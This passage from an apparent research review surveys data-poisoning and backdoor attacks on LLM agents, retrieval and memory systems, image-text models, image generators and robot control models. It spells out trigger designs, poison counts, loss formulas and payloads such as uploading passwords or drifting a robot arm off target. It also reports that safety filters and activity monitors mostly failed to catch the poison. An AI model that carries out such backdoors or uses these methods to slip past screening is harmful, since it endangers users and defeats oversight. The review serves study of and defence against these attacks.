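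$$50{,}000 \times \frac{0.1\%}{0.01\%} = 500{,}000$$

Since 0.1% of the corpus is 100 million tokens, each document averaged about 200 tokens. The average is the same in the run with 2,500 documents, which made up 0.0005% of the corpus.

This is 2,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but the two results are compatible. Their gibberish backdoor only had to work immediately after pretraining, and any random text counted as success. The agent had to write one particular command after three stages of clean training, in a conversation format that never appeared in the poisoned data.

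The agent documents were also shorter. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 of the agent documents would contain only about 50,000. This partly explains why the agent attack failed completely with 250 documents. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer comparison. In that run, when the prompt contained the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in about 0.07% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. It never produced the payload on the same tasks without this trigger. A backdoor this weak would be useful only to an attacker whose trigger reached a very large number of agents.

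The researchers also chose the 0.1% rate, about half a million documents, in advance rather than measuring a minimum. For the path trigger in the largest model, they tested no amount between 250 documents and the full half million. Most of the runs with fewer documents used the rare string, with one run per setting, and their results were erratic. With 50,000 documents, the largest model reached 0.8%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on less clean text reached 20.8%, more than any of the three runs at that size with the full 0.1%.

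If the attacker really needs 500,000 documents, getting them into a corpus would be hard. By Graf and colleagues' estimate of how often a planted comment survives filtering, the attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments, even if every site published them. An attacker who ran their own websites would have an easier time.

### Backdoors inherited from a downloaded model

An attacker who supplies the model needs far fewer examples. Zhan and colleagues studied this threat in coding agents. A comment in the code or the task description triggered their backdoor, which made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. They planted the backdoor in three models and then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, first on 5,000 recorded sessions of successful bug fixing and then with reinforcement learning.

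SFT cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 test sessions with one attempt each, so the rise from 7% to 8% is a single session. The payload never appeared in the 100 sessions without the trigger.

The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for fixing bugs, or for coming close, and none of its tasks contained the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues saw the same thing in their customer-service agent, where reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% while the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99%.

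The two studies got different results from clean SFT, however. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Zhan and colleagues, who went through their 5,000 sessions almost five times, may have trained for longer, but the models, tasks and payloads also differed. The choice of clean data may matter too. More training on the same sessions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to about 16%, whereas training on 4,871 new sessions lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were failed attempts at fixing bugs, and the model trained on them for longer, so the larger drop may not be because they were new.

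An attacker can also prepare a backdoor before release so that more of it survives the developer's training. But planting the backdoor in the largest model reduced the number of bugs the model fixed in a standard test from 101 out of 300 to 20, a drop that a developer who knew the original model's score would notice.

### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

Developers often train a cheap agent on recordings of a stronger one doing similar tasks. Boisvert and colleagues first assumed that an attacker could add poisoned recordings directly. With about 4,000 recordings of customer-service sessions, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave the attack a success rate of 1%, and 100 raised it to 97.1%. For a web-browsing agent, the attack needed 225 poisoned examples to work at all and 454 to reach a success rate of 99.1%. These sharp thresholds resemble the one Souly and colleagues found, but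 Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data to test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered.

They also compared triggers on the same web tasks, with 5% of the data poisoned. A trigger written as a natural accessibility label worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random codes of the same length. This makes it more likely that the gap between file paths and the rare string in Hu and colleagues' results comes partly from the triggers, not just the tasks.

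The attacker may not need access to the recordings. In what Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction (a prompt injection) in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher obeys it while making a recording, and the new agent learns from the recording to do the same. When the trained agents were shown the same hidden instruction, the customer-service agent obeyed it every time, compared with 17% of the time without the poisoned training, and the web agent obeyed it 91.7% of the time, compared with 41%.

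Filters designed to catch unsafe content mostly missed these recordings. The best, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, which would leave fewer than 400 of the original 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect, but they did not train an agent on the remaining examples. On the customer-service recordings, another filter flagged half of the harmless sessions because they contained addresses and card numbers.

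### Poisoning what an agent looks up or remembers

Many agents search a document collection before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Others save notes from one session for use in the next. An attacker can tamper with the documents or the notes.

An attacker needs to plant very little text, because the agent reads only the few entries that best match its current request. Other documents don't weaken the attack as long as the planted text ranks above them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that made a model give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time by planting five texts for each target question in a collection of millions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced this to one text per question.

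Whereas those attacks target particular questions, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) works on any request that contains a trigger. The search software converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest to the request's. The researchers looked for a trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request into a separate region, far from those of ordinary requests. They then added a few malicious examples to the database with embeddings in that region, so that requests with the trigger retrieve them and other requests almost never do. The malicious examples made up less than 0.1% of the database, and normal performance fell by less than 1%.

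For any attack of this kind, success takes two steps:

$$P(\text{payload}) = P(\text{poison retrieved}) \times P(\text{payload} \mid \text{poison retrieved})$$

Chen and colleagues report that triggered requests retrieved the poison 82% of the time and that the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The attack therefore succeeded in roughly 77% of the cases where a request retrieved the poison.

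Memory poisoning can start with something the agent reads by chance. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, then observed the agent in later sessions where the instruction could reach it only through its memory. They tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
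|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, and once it was retrieved, the agent obeyed it about equally often with each system. The systems differed mostly in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti, for example, keeps the full session but returns short facts extracted from it, and these facts often left out the instruction. The poison could also multiply, because an agent that obeyed the instruction sometimes saved a record of doing so.

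These agents started with empty memories, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta, even though they had refined the wording to suit each system.

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on an agent's memory, planning and tools. In OpenAI's models, memory attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time on average, tool attacks 60.3% and planning attacks 43.6%. But each category contained different attacks, so the part of the agent targeted may not explain the gaps. The averages also omit a web-shopping task, in which memory attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on three of the four models tested.

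Poisoned memory is easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights. The owner can read the entries and delete the bad ones, if they can identify them. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when an agent saves a memory are much less effective against entries subtler than a plain falsehood, such as those that do harm only in combination. Replacing the model doesn't help, because the new one will read the same entries.

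A backdoor in the weights affects every copy of the model, while a poisoned memory normally affects only one user's agent. Matsuoka notes that this limit disappears when many agents share a memory store. A poisoned memory could also affect a new agent's weights if a developer trains it on recordings of an agent that followed the memory's instructions.

### Limits on what an agent can do

However a backdoor is planted or triggered, its payload does harm only if the agent's software carries it out. Hu and colleagues therefore consider checking the agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They suggest isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, giving it only the permissions it needs, and requiring approval for risky commands. They did not test these measures or estimate their overhead.

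Cutting off internet access would stop the agent from downloading a malicious script or uploading passwords. It would also stop the agent from installing software or looking up documentation, unless someone maintained a list of permitted addresses. A web-browsing agent could not do its job with only a short list. Boisvert and colleagues add that an attacker who expected such a block could choose a different payload, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved account.

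Human approval takes time and attention. If an agent issues 500 commands a day and 5% need approval, someone has to make 25 decisions a day and may soon start approving them by habit. The reviewer also has to recognise the malicious command. The backdoor worked best in the tests with file paths, where the user had asked the agent to set up software, so a reviewer could easily approve the malicious command as part of the setup.

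Automatic screening has not worked well so far. Boisvert and colleagues had two safety models inspect their agents' actions, and the attacks succeeded about as often as before. They also tried a monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It flagged every attacked task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the data used to calibrate it differed from the agents' real work. Sending a customer's details to a server may be part of the job or a theft, so a useful screener would have to consider the user's request and the steps before each action. This would require more computing for every action and give another system access to private data.

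Limits on memory also make an agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Defences against prompt injection stopped only some of the memory attacks.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage a backdoor can do, even if nobody recognises the attack. A backdoored coding agent can't upload a password file it has no access to, or delete a database without permission to do so. But some legitimate tasks need those permissions. The owner can grant them for a single task and withdraw them afterwards, but then has to decide what each task requires, and a triggered agent can still misuse whatever the owner grants.

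## Poisoning models of images and text

Many chatbots and agents accept images as well as text, and the part that processes images was usually trained on captioned pictures from the web. An attacker can add false captions to such data, or take over expired web addresses that an image dataset still lists.

### Learning from image-caption pairs

A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has two encoders. The image encoder *f* turns a picture *a* into an embedding, and the text encoder *g* does the same for a caption *b*. Training adjusts both encoders so that each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. For picture *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, a common form of the loss is

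$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\langle f(a_i),\, g(b_i)\rangle/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\langle f(a_i),\, g(b_j)\rangle/\tau\big)}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two embeddings point the same way, and τ is a scaling constant. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the pictures.

The finished model can sort pictures into categories without further training. The user writes a description of each category, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

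The contrastive loss depends only on which caption is paired with which picture, not on whether the caption is true. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, exploited this by pairing one photo with captions about something else, such as basketball. Training can fit a false pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's, and only the first helps this attacker. They therefore searched the dataset for many different captions containing the word "basketball", because it is easier for training to move one picture's embedding than those of all the captions.

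Three false image-text pairs in a dataset of 3 million made the model put the chosen photo in the attacker's category 40% of the time. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would do so about 0.1% of the time. The model processed each false pair 30 times, though, once in each pass over the training data.

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a checkerboard patch covering about half a percent of the picture on many different pictures and gave them all captions for the same category. The patch was the only thing these pictures reliably had in common. With 300 of these picture-caption pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the model put new pictures with the patch in the attacker's category 50% of the time. Two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 is the maximum, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78.

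The study also anticipated the later finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The backdoor worked equally well with 300 poisoned pairs whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 poisoned pairs, it worked in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened in larger ones, so clean data could still dilute an attack that used few poisoned pairs. The attack on a single photo was also harder in a larger dataset, succeeding only 20% of the time with 15 false pairs among 15 million. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

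These models and datasets were small even for 2021, but the attack has also worked at a larger scale. The 1,000 replaced images in the LAION-400M experiment described earlier made up only 0.00025% of the data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) also lists later attacks that poison the fine-tuning data or tamper with the training process. It notes that many defences designed for ordinary image classifiers need category labels, which web captions don't provide.

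### Triggers in a picture, a question or both

Models that answer questions about images often reuse a contrastive image encoder, which produces one embedding for each small region of the picture. A second network, the projector, converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and the question as one sequence. A backdoor in the encoder can therefore affect every model built on it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, BadVision, which makes the encoder treat any picture containing the trigger as if it showed something the attacker chose.

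Attackers can also poison the images used in fine-tuning. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, an attack in which a trigger in the image makes the model insert a fixed piece of text into its answer. The rest of the answer still describes the image correctly, so a user may take the inserted text for an odd mistake.

The trigger can also be in the question, as in a text-only model, or be split between the picture and the question. In the 2022 Dual-Key attack, cited by Li and colleagues, the payload appears only when the picture contains one pattern and the question contains another, so a defender who tests pictures and questions separately would not find the backdoor.

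A newer kind of trigger is a mismatch between picture and text, such as a question about a green car when the car in the picture is red. Li and colleagues attribute it to a 2025 attack called BadSem. The picture and the question are both ordinary, so a search for odd patterns in either would fail. But users sometimes make such mistakes, which could expose the backdoor.

### A text backdoor that a picture can set off

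The language model processes words and pictures in the same form, so a picture might also activate a backdoor learned from text alone. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They fine-tuned the models on poisoned text, using 16 combinations of trigger and payload, and left the image encoders unchanged. They then tried to set off the payload with an ordinary question and an altered picture.

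If the trigger is the word "OpenAI", the attacker changes a picture slightly until the embedding of one region resembles that of the word. The language model then responds as though the word were in the question. To make such a picture, the attacker must know the original trigger and have the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues scored the picture trigger against the text trigger. When the picture raised the attack success rate (ASR), the score was

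$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{picture}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{no trigger}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{text}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

Most scores were above 0, and several were above 1, which means the picture worked better than the original trigger. A high score can come with a low success rate. If the text trigger raised the rate from 2% to 4% and the picture raised it to 6%, the score would be 2. These tests also appear to have placed the trigger's embedding directly in the picture's part of the sequence, which is easier than finding a real picture that produces it.

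In a smaller test, the researchers took 100 photos for each of eight backdoored models and tried to alter each photo until it set off the payload. They compared their method with a direct search, which ignores the text trigger and changes the picture until the model gives the desired answer.

| Model | Payload | Photos that worked, using the text trigger | Photos that worked, direct search |
|---|---|---:|---:|
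| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B | Refusing to answer | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL-3 2B | Refusing to answer | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 1B | Negative answers | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 8B | Refusing to answer | 4 | None |
| Gemma 3 4B | Refusing to answer | 4 | None |
| Gemma 3 4B | Negative answers | None | None |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | Negative answers | None | None |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | Negative answers | None | None |

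The attack therefore works, but not reliably. Its clearest advantage was that it needed less computation. On the largest model, both searches always succeeded, but each step of the direct search took 22 times as much computation.

This result means that defenders could not rule out a picture trigger by checking every training picture or by screening users' questions for suspicious words. Wang and colleagues suggest using models that keep picture and text embeddings apart and connect them through a separate cross-attention mechanism. Their preliminary tests of such a model were encouraging, but they warn that this design may perform worse and that attackers could adapt to it.

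### Poison that looks like an ordinary photo

The false captions that Carlini and Terzis used are easy to spot because the photo clearly doesn't show basketball. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses captions that match the images. In one of its attacks, a model shown a photo of Donald Trump identifies him as Joe Biden. The poisoned examples are accurately described photos of Biden, with tiny pixel changes that make the image encoder produce nearly the same embedding as for a photo of Trump.

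If *x<sub>d</sub>* is the photo of Biden, *x<sub>o</sub>* the photo of Trump and *F* the image encoder, the attacker looks for a poisoned photo *x<sub>p</sub>* that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\; \lVert F(x_p) - F(x_o)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_p - x_d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The limit ε keeps every colour value so close to the original that people can't see the difference. During training, the model learns to connect an embedding typical of Trump with the name Biden. The attack needs no special trigger, so any user who asks about a photo of Trump may get the wrong name.

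Xu and colleagues added the poison to 3,500 clean image descriptions and used the mixture to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful when the model's answer gave the attacker's label instead of the correct one. With 30 poisoned examples, the success rate was above 60%. With 50, it was above 95% for Trump and Biden, and above 80% in a task where the model had to confuse a car's check-engine light with its low-fuel light. Scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed. The researchers used only one clean dataset, so the results don't show how many poisoned examples an attack would need with a larger one.

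They also taught models to describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. Human raters found the answers coherent. The video-game result is harder to interpret because a model trained on clean data already made that claim for roughly half the test pictures.

An attacker doesn't need the victim's own image encoder. Poison made with two other models was generally effective on LLaVA-1.5, though less so. It also still worked after random cropping and resizing during training, and after JPEG compression in three of the four tasks. Xu and colleagues did not test any defences.

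### Nightshade and image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar alteration against image generators to protect artists. These generators learn from captioned pictures to turn written prompts into pictures. A poisoned picture might look like a dog and be captioned as one, while its hidden alteration gives it the features of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog.

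Earlier poisoning attacks often needed to poison close to 20% of the training data, which would be impossible in a dataset of billions of pictures. But few of those pictures concern any one subject. Shan and colleagues found that about 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open generator at the time. The effect spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy". Poisoning 250 subjects in the same model made its pictures worse for prompts in general. The attack still worked after further training on clean pictures, and largely survived the defences they tried.

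Artists use Nightshade because they have few other ways to keep their work out of training data. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request, and courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is illegal. Nightshade is meant to make unauthorised copying expensive, while Glaze, a related tool from the same group, is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, which shows strong demand but not how many altered pictures reached a training set. The measured damage comes from models that the researchers poisoned themselves.

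Developers also have countermeasures. Anyone can download Nightshade, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used it to make as many poisoned pictures as they needed and trained a detector on them. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the detector reconstructs the hidden alteration and ignores what the picture shows. This is possible because the alterations are more regular than the pictures that contain them. LightShed then subtracts any alteration it finds from the picture.

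LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. At that rate, getting 100 poisoned pictures past the detector would require about

$$\frac{100}{1 - 0.9998} = 500{,}000$$

If a developer only discarded the flagged pictures, the artists would get what they wanted, but LightShed threatens them because it can also clean the pictures and make them usable for training. The University of Cambridge concludes that Glaze and Nightshade cannot reliably prevent this, and experts quoted by Scientific American don't consider such tools a long-term solution.

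A developer may not need a specialised tool to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies, and it worked better than LightShed against one anti-imitation tool. The case studies covered watermarks and protection against deepfakes and style imitation, so they are only indirect evidence about Nightshade. Better editing models also removed more of the protection, which is a lasting problem for artists because they can't update a picture once someone has copied it.

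The same cleaning might work against a malicious attack such as Shadowcast, which relies on similar alterations. However, if the attacker keeps the method secret, defenders have no examples to train a detector on. They can avoid this problem by running every picture through an editing model, which is practical for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but would take a great deal of compute for billions.

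### Hidden poison and physical triggers

An attacker can change every pixel in a picture by an amount too small to see, whereas a changed word in a sentence is visible. Someone reviewing samples by hand would notice false captions or gibberish, but not samples poisoned by the Shadowcast attack, because their pictures and descriptions match.

The trigger in an image can also be a physical object. An attacker who can't alter a model's input files may still be able to place an object in front of its camera, and Wang and colleagues cite a practical demonstration against a model of this kind. This matters most for robots, which act on what their cameras record.

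A physical trigger can appear anywhere in a camera's view, so the backdoor must work wherever the trigger is. Carlini and Terzis found that a patch always placed in the same corner during training worked less well elsewhere in the image. When they placed the patch at random, the model needed more than about 300 poisoned pairs to learn the backdoor well, but the patch then worked wherever it appeared. A physical trigger must be visible to the camera, and so usually to people nearby, but it can be an ordinary object, such as the reading glasses in the 2017 face-recognition attack.

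## Backdoors in robot control models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually make one by further training an image-text model on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, the open model that most attack studies use, combines pretrained image encoders with a 7-billion-parameter language model and was trained on 970,000 recordings. A backdoor in a VLA can make a robot arm drop what it is carrying or swing towards a person, and nobody reviews the movement before it happens.

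### How a VLA learns to move

At each step the model receives an image *v*, the instruction *ℓ* and, in many designs, the robot's own state *s*, such as the angles of its joints. For an arm with a gripper, the output is usually seven numbers:

$$a = (m_1, m_2, m_3,\; r_1, r_2, r_3,\; g)$$

The first three set how far the arm moves its hand in each direction, and the next three set how far it rotates the hand. The last, *g*, opens or closes the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model runs again.

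OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and predicts an interval the way a language model predicts the next word. Another open model, π<sub>0</sub>, uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a smooth movement. Many VLAs, including π<sub>0</sub>, also predict a block of future movements at once, typically 10 to 100 of them. This saves computation, but the robot carries out the block without using new pictures to correct it.

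To make training data, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the images, the instruction, the joint positions and the movements. The model then learns to copy these demonstrations by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_t, \ell, s_t)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the recorded movement *a<sub>t</sub>*. The loss depends only on how well the model matches the recording, so a harmful movement counts as a correct answer if a demonstration contains it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) makes this point about four VLAs, including OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub>, that represent movements differently but all learn from demonstrations.

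Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations from their own robot, and these datasets can be small. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings per task, so poisoning 10% of the data meant altering only ten. Because recording a robot is slow and expensive, developers also share datasets online, and an attacker could publish a poisoned one.

### Poisoned demonstrations

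A poisoned demonstration pairs an observation that contains the trigger with a movement that the attacker wants. An attacker can make one by recording it directly, as Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Human operators put a box with a toxic-material label in the scene and left the instruction unchanged. Instead of moving the object that the instruction named, they steered the arm to pick up the box and put it down on the right. Their 10% poison rate works out to about 56 malicious recordings alongside 500 clean ones.

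Editing existing recordings takes less work. In *DropVLA*, an attack first released as TabVLA, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a red dot to the images from a moment when the robot was holding something and changed the recorded gripper command from closed to open. They changed eight steps in a row because training cuts each recording into overlapping eight-step blocks, and isolated changes could have given the model conflicting targets.

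In an edited recording, the later images still show the gripper holding the object after the gripper is commanded to open. A developer could look for such mismatches by replaying the commands in a simulator. This check would not flag the recordings of the toxic box, because the arm made the recorded movements, but anyone who watched one of those videos could see the arm pick up the wrong object.

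The success of an attack also depends on which false movements are used in the poisoned data. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that poisoning OpenVLA's data with random movements made the model fail every task, even without the trigger. Guo and colleagues had more success with random movements, but did better by reversing every movement in the original recording. In SmolVLA, a small open model, reversed movements made triggered tasks fail 89% to 92% of the time, compared with 68% to 76% for random ones. Performance without the trigger was also better, at about 90% to 92% compared with 69% to 79%. A model can learn the rule that produces reversed movements, but random movements have no pattern to learn beyond their average. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues describe a related problem. They argue that simple attacks on a VLA's vision fail because the clean and poisoned goals pull the weights in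 conflicting directions during training.

### Image, object and joint-position triggers

The red dot worked with very little poisoned data. Xu, Li and colleagues poisoned 0.31% of their 432 recordings, which is one or two, and the gripper then opened in 98.7% of triggered trials. When the trigger was an ordinary adverb at the end of the instruction, a 5% poison rate worked every time, but a 0.31% rate worked in only 31% of trials on average. That average covers three training runs, which varied so much that the backdoor must have worked well in one and hardly at all in the others.

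Most changes to the dot's appearance did not weaken the attack. A triangle worked as well as a circle, and so did a dot that was twice as large or mostly transparent. But when the researchers moved the dot from the corner of the image to the centre, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The dot had been in the same corner throughout training. The researchers had also switched off the random image changes that developers often use in training, and those changes might have made the dot's position matter less.

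This is a serious problem for a physical trigger, because a stationary object shifts position in the image as the robot's camera moves. On a real Franka arm, with a blue cube as the trigger and 4% of the recordings poisoned, the attack worked in only 20% of 200 trials. *BEAT*, which describes object triggers for robots and other agents that plan from images, adds that an object's appearance also changes with angle and lighting. Size may be less of an obstacle, since Zhou and colleagues found that a trigger object's colour made a large difference to their attack but its size made very little.

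Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting position as the trigger instead of a camera image. They used a search program to find a small shift in the joint angles that a model could learn to recognise but a person would probably not notice. They imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician, who can reset the arm's joints without arousing suspicion. In tests on a real, low-cost arm, with five models and five tasks, the robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials. BadVLA's image trigger caused failure in 54% to 76% of trials on the same arm. The comparison does not include clean models started from the shifted position, so the unusual start may have caused some of the failures without the backdoor.

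A trigger can also combine several inputs. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) trained SmolVLA to misbehave only when a joint position, a faint image pattern and a keyword in the instruction occurred together. A second keyword switched the payload off even if the position and pattern were still present. The full trigger worked on 63% to 71% of inputs, but this required a 20% poison rate. The researchers tested the model on individual camera frames, so these figures measure predicted movements, not completed tasks. A simpler trigger with only the position and the pattern worked as intended on one dataset, but on the other, one part alone set off the payload about as often as both together.

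### BadVLA and the separation of trigger from task

*TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors while a robot is running, shows three attacks on a robot arm given the task of putting a can of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm wanders away from the objects. Under DropVLA, it approaches one of them, but the gripper opens at the wrong moment. Under GoBA, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, it smoothly picks up the toxic box and carries it away.

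BadVLA has the least specific aim of the three, since the attacker never chooses a wrong movement. The attacker does need to control training, as a company that trains models for customers would. They first retrain only the part of the model that processes the input, *f*<sub>θ</sub>, and keep an untouched copy, *f*<sub>ref</sub>, for comparison. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is a clean input and *x′<sub>i</sub>* is the same input with the trigger, this stage minimises

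$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(x'_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The first term preserves the model's representations of clean inputs. The second pushes the representations of triggered inputs far away from them, and α sets the balance between the two terms. This stage reduced the cosine similarity between the representations of an image with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21.

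In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations alone. The rest learns to do the tasks well, but only from normal representations. The trigger later produces a representation unlike anything in that training, and the robot's movements make no sense. They often start out almost normal and then drift off course as errors build up.

Because the two stages are separate, learning the trigger doesn't interfere with learning the task. When the trigger was a patch in the image, OpenVLA completed about 96% of tasks without the patch and none with it. Removing the second term of the loss left the trigger with almost no effect, and removing the first reduced normal performance to 74%. Unlike DropVLA's dot, the patch also worked in different parts of the image, perhaps because the attacker changed how the model represents images instead of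 teaching it one response from a few examples.

### Small errors that add up

A robot that suddenly drops things will attract attention. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, designed a backdoor that makes the arm narrowly miss its target, which looks like an ordinary mistake. It exploits the blocks of movements that many VLAs produce. Each movement is relative to the last position, so if the backdoor adds a small error δ<sub>i</sub> to each of *K* movements, the hand ends up off target by

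$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

An error of 1 mm per step becomes 5 cm after 50 steps. If the model produced one movement at a time, it would get a new picture after the first millimetre and could correct the error.

A constant error would start with a small jolt, which software that monitors a robot's speed and acceleration could detect. The attack therefore increased the error gradually, and only during the last part of the approach to an object, when the arm has little time to recover. On the LIBERO benchmark, the attack succeeded in 93.2% of trials with less than 2% of the data poisoned, and the robot completed 95.3% of tasks when the trigger was absent.

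The weakness is in the controller's design, and a shorter block would limit it. In the example, replanning every 10 steps would cut the drift before the next picture arrived from 5 cm to 1 cm, but the model would have to run five times as often.

### Why steering is harder than causing failure

To carry out the attacker's plan, a robot has to get every stage right. If the stages have success probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>n</sub>*, each given that the earlier ones went well, then

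$$P(\text{plan succeeds}) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

If the plan has five stages and each has a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole plan succeeds 59% of the time. An attacker who only wants the user's task to fail needs to spoil just one stage. If the trigger has a 50% chance of spoiling each stage, the task fails 97% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the GoBA results show a similar gap.

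Zhou and colleagues recorded whether the robot touched the toxic box and whether it put the box in the right place. With the box in view, OpenVLA failed the user's task in 98.9% of trials but achieved the attacker's goal in only 58.4%. In another 37%, it touched the box but didn't put it in the right place. With π<sub>0</sub>, the attacker's goal succeeded in 97.0% of trials. When objects were hard to grasp, the robot tried more often but finished less often, so the robot's skill limited the attack.

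The strong result for π<sub>0</sub> also bears on whether attacks work across model designs. An, Luo and colleagues argue in *FlowHijack* that attacks made for models that predict movements as tokens don't directly apply to flow-matching models such as π<sub>0</sub>. That may be true of attacks that interfere with how a model generates movements. But an attacker who only supplies demonstrations doesn't need to know how the model works, and in the experiment above, the flow-matching model was easier to steer.

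### AttackVLA: the attacks side by side

Differences in models, tasks and definitions make most of these studies hard to compare. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests several attacks on the same three models: OpenVLA; SpatialVLA, which adds information about three-dimensional position; and π<sub>0</sub>-fast, a version of π<sub>0</sub> that predicts movements as tokens. The tests covered four LIBERO task sets of ten tasks each, and every backdoor attack used a 4% poison rate.

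The researchers also added their own attack, BackdoorVLA. Its trigger is an object in the scene plus a keyword in the instruction, and its payload is a long sequence of movements taken from another demonstration. They counted the attack as successful only if the robot carried out that sequence. The table gives averages over the four task sets.

| Attack and trigger | Aim | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π<sub>0</sub>-fast |
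|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadVLA, image patch | Make the task fail | 100% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
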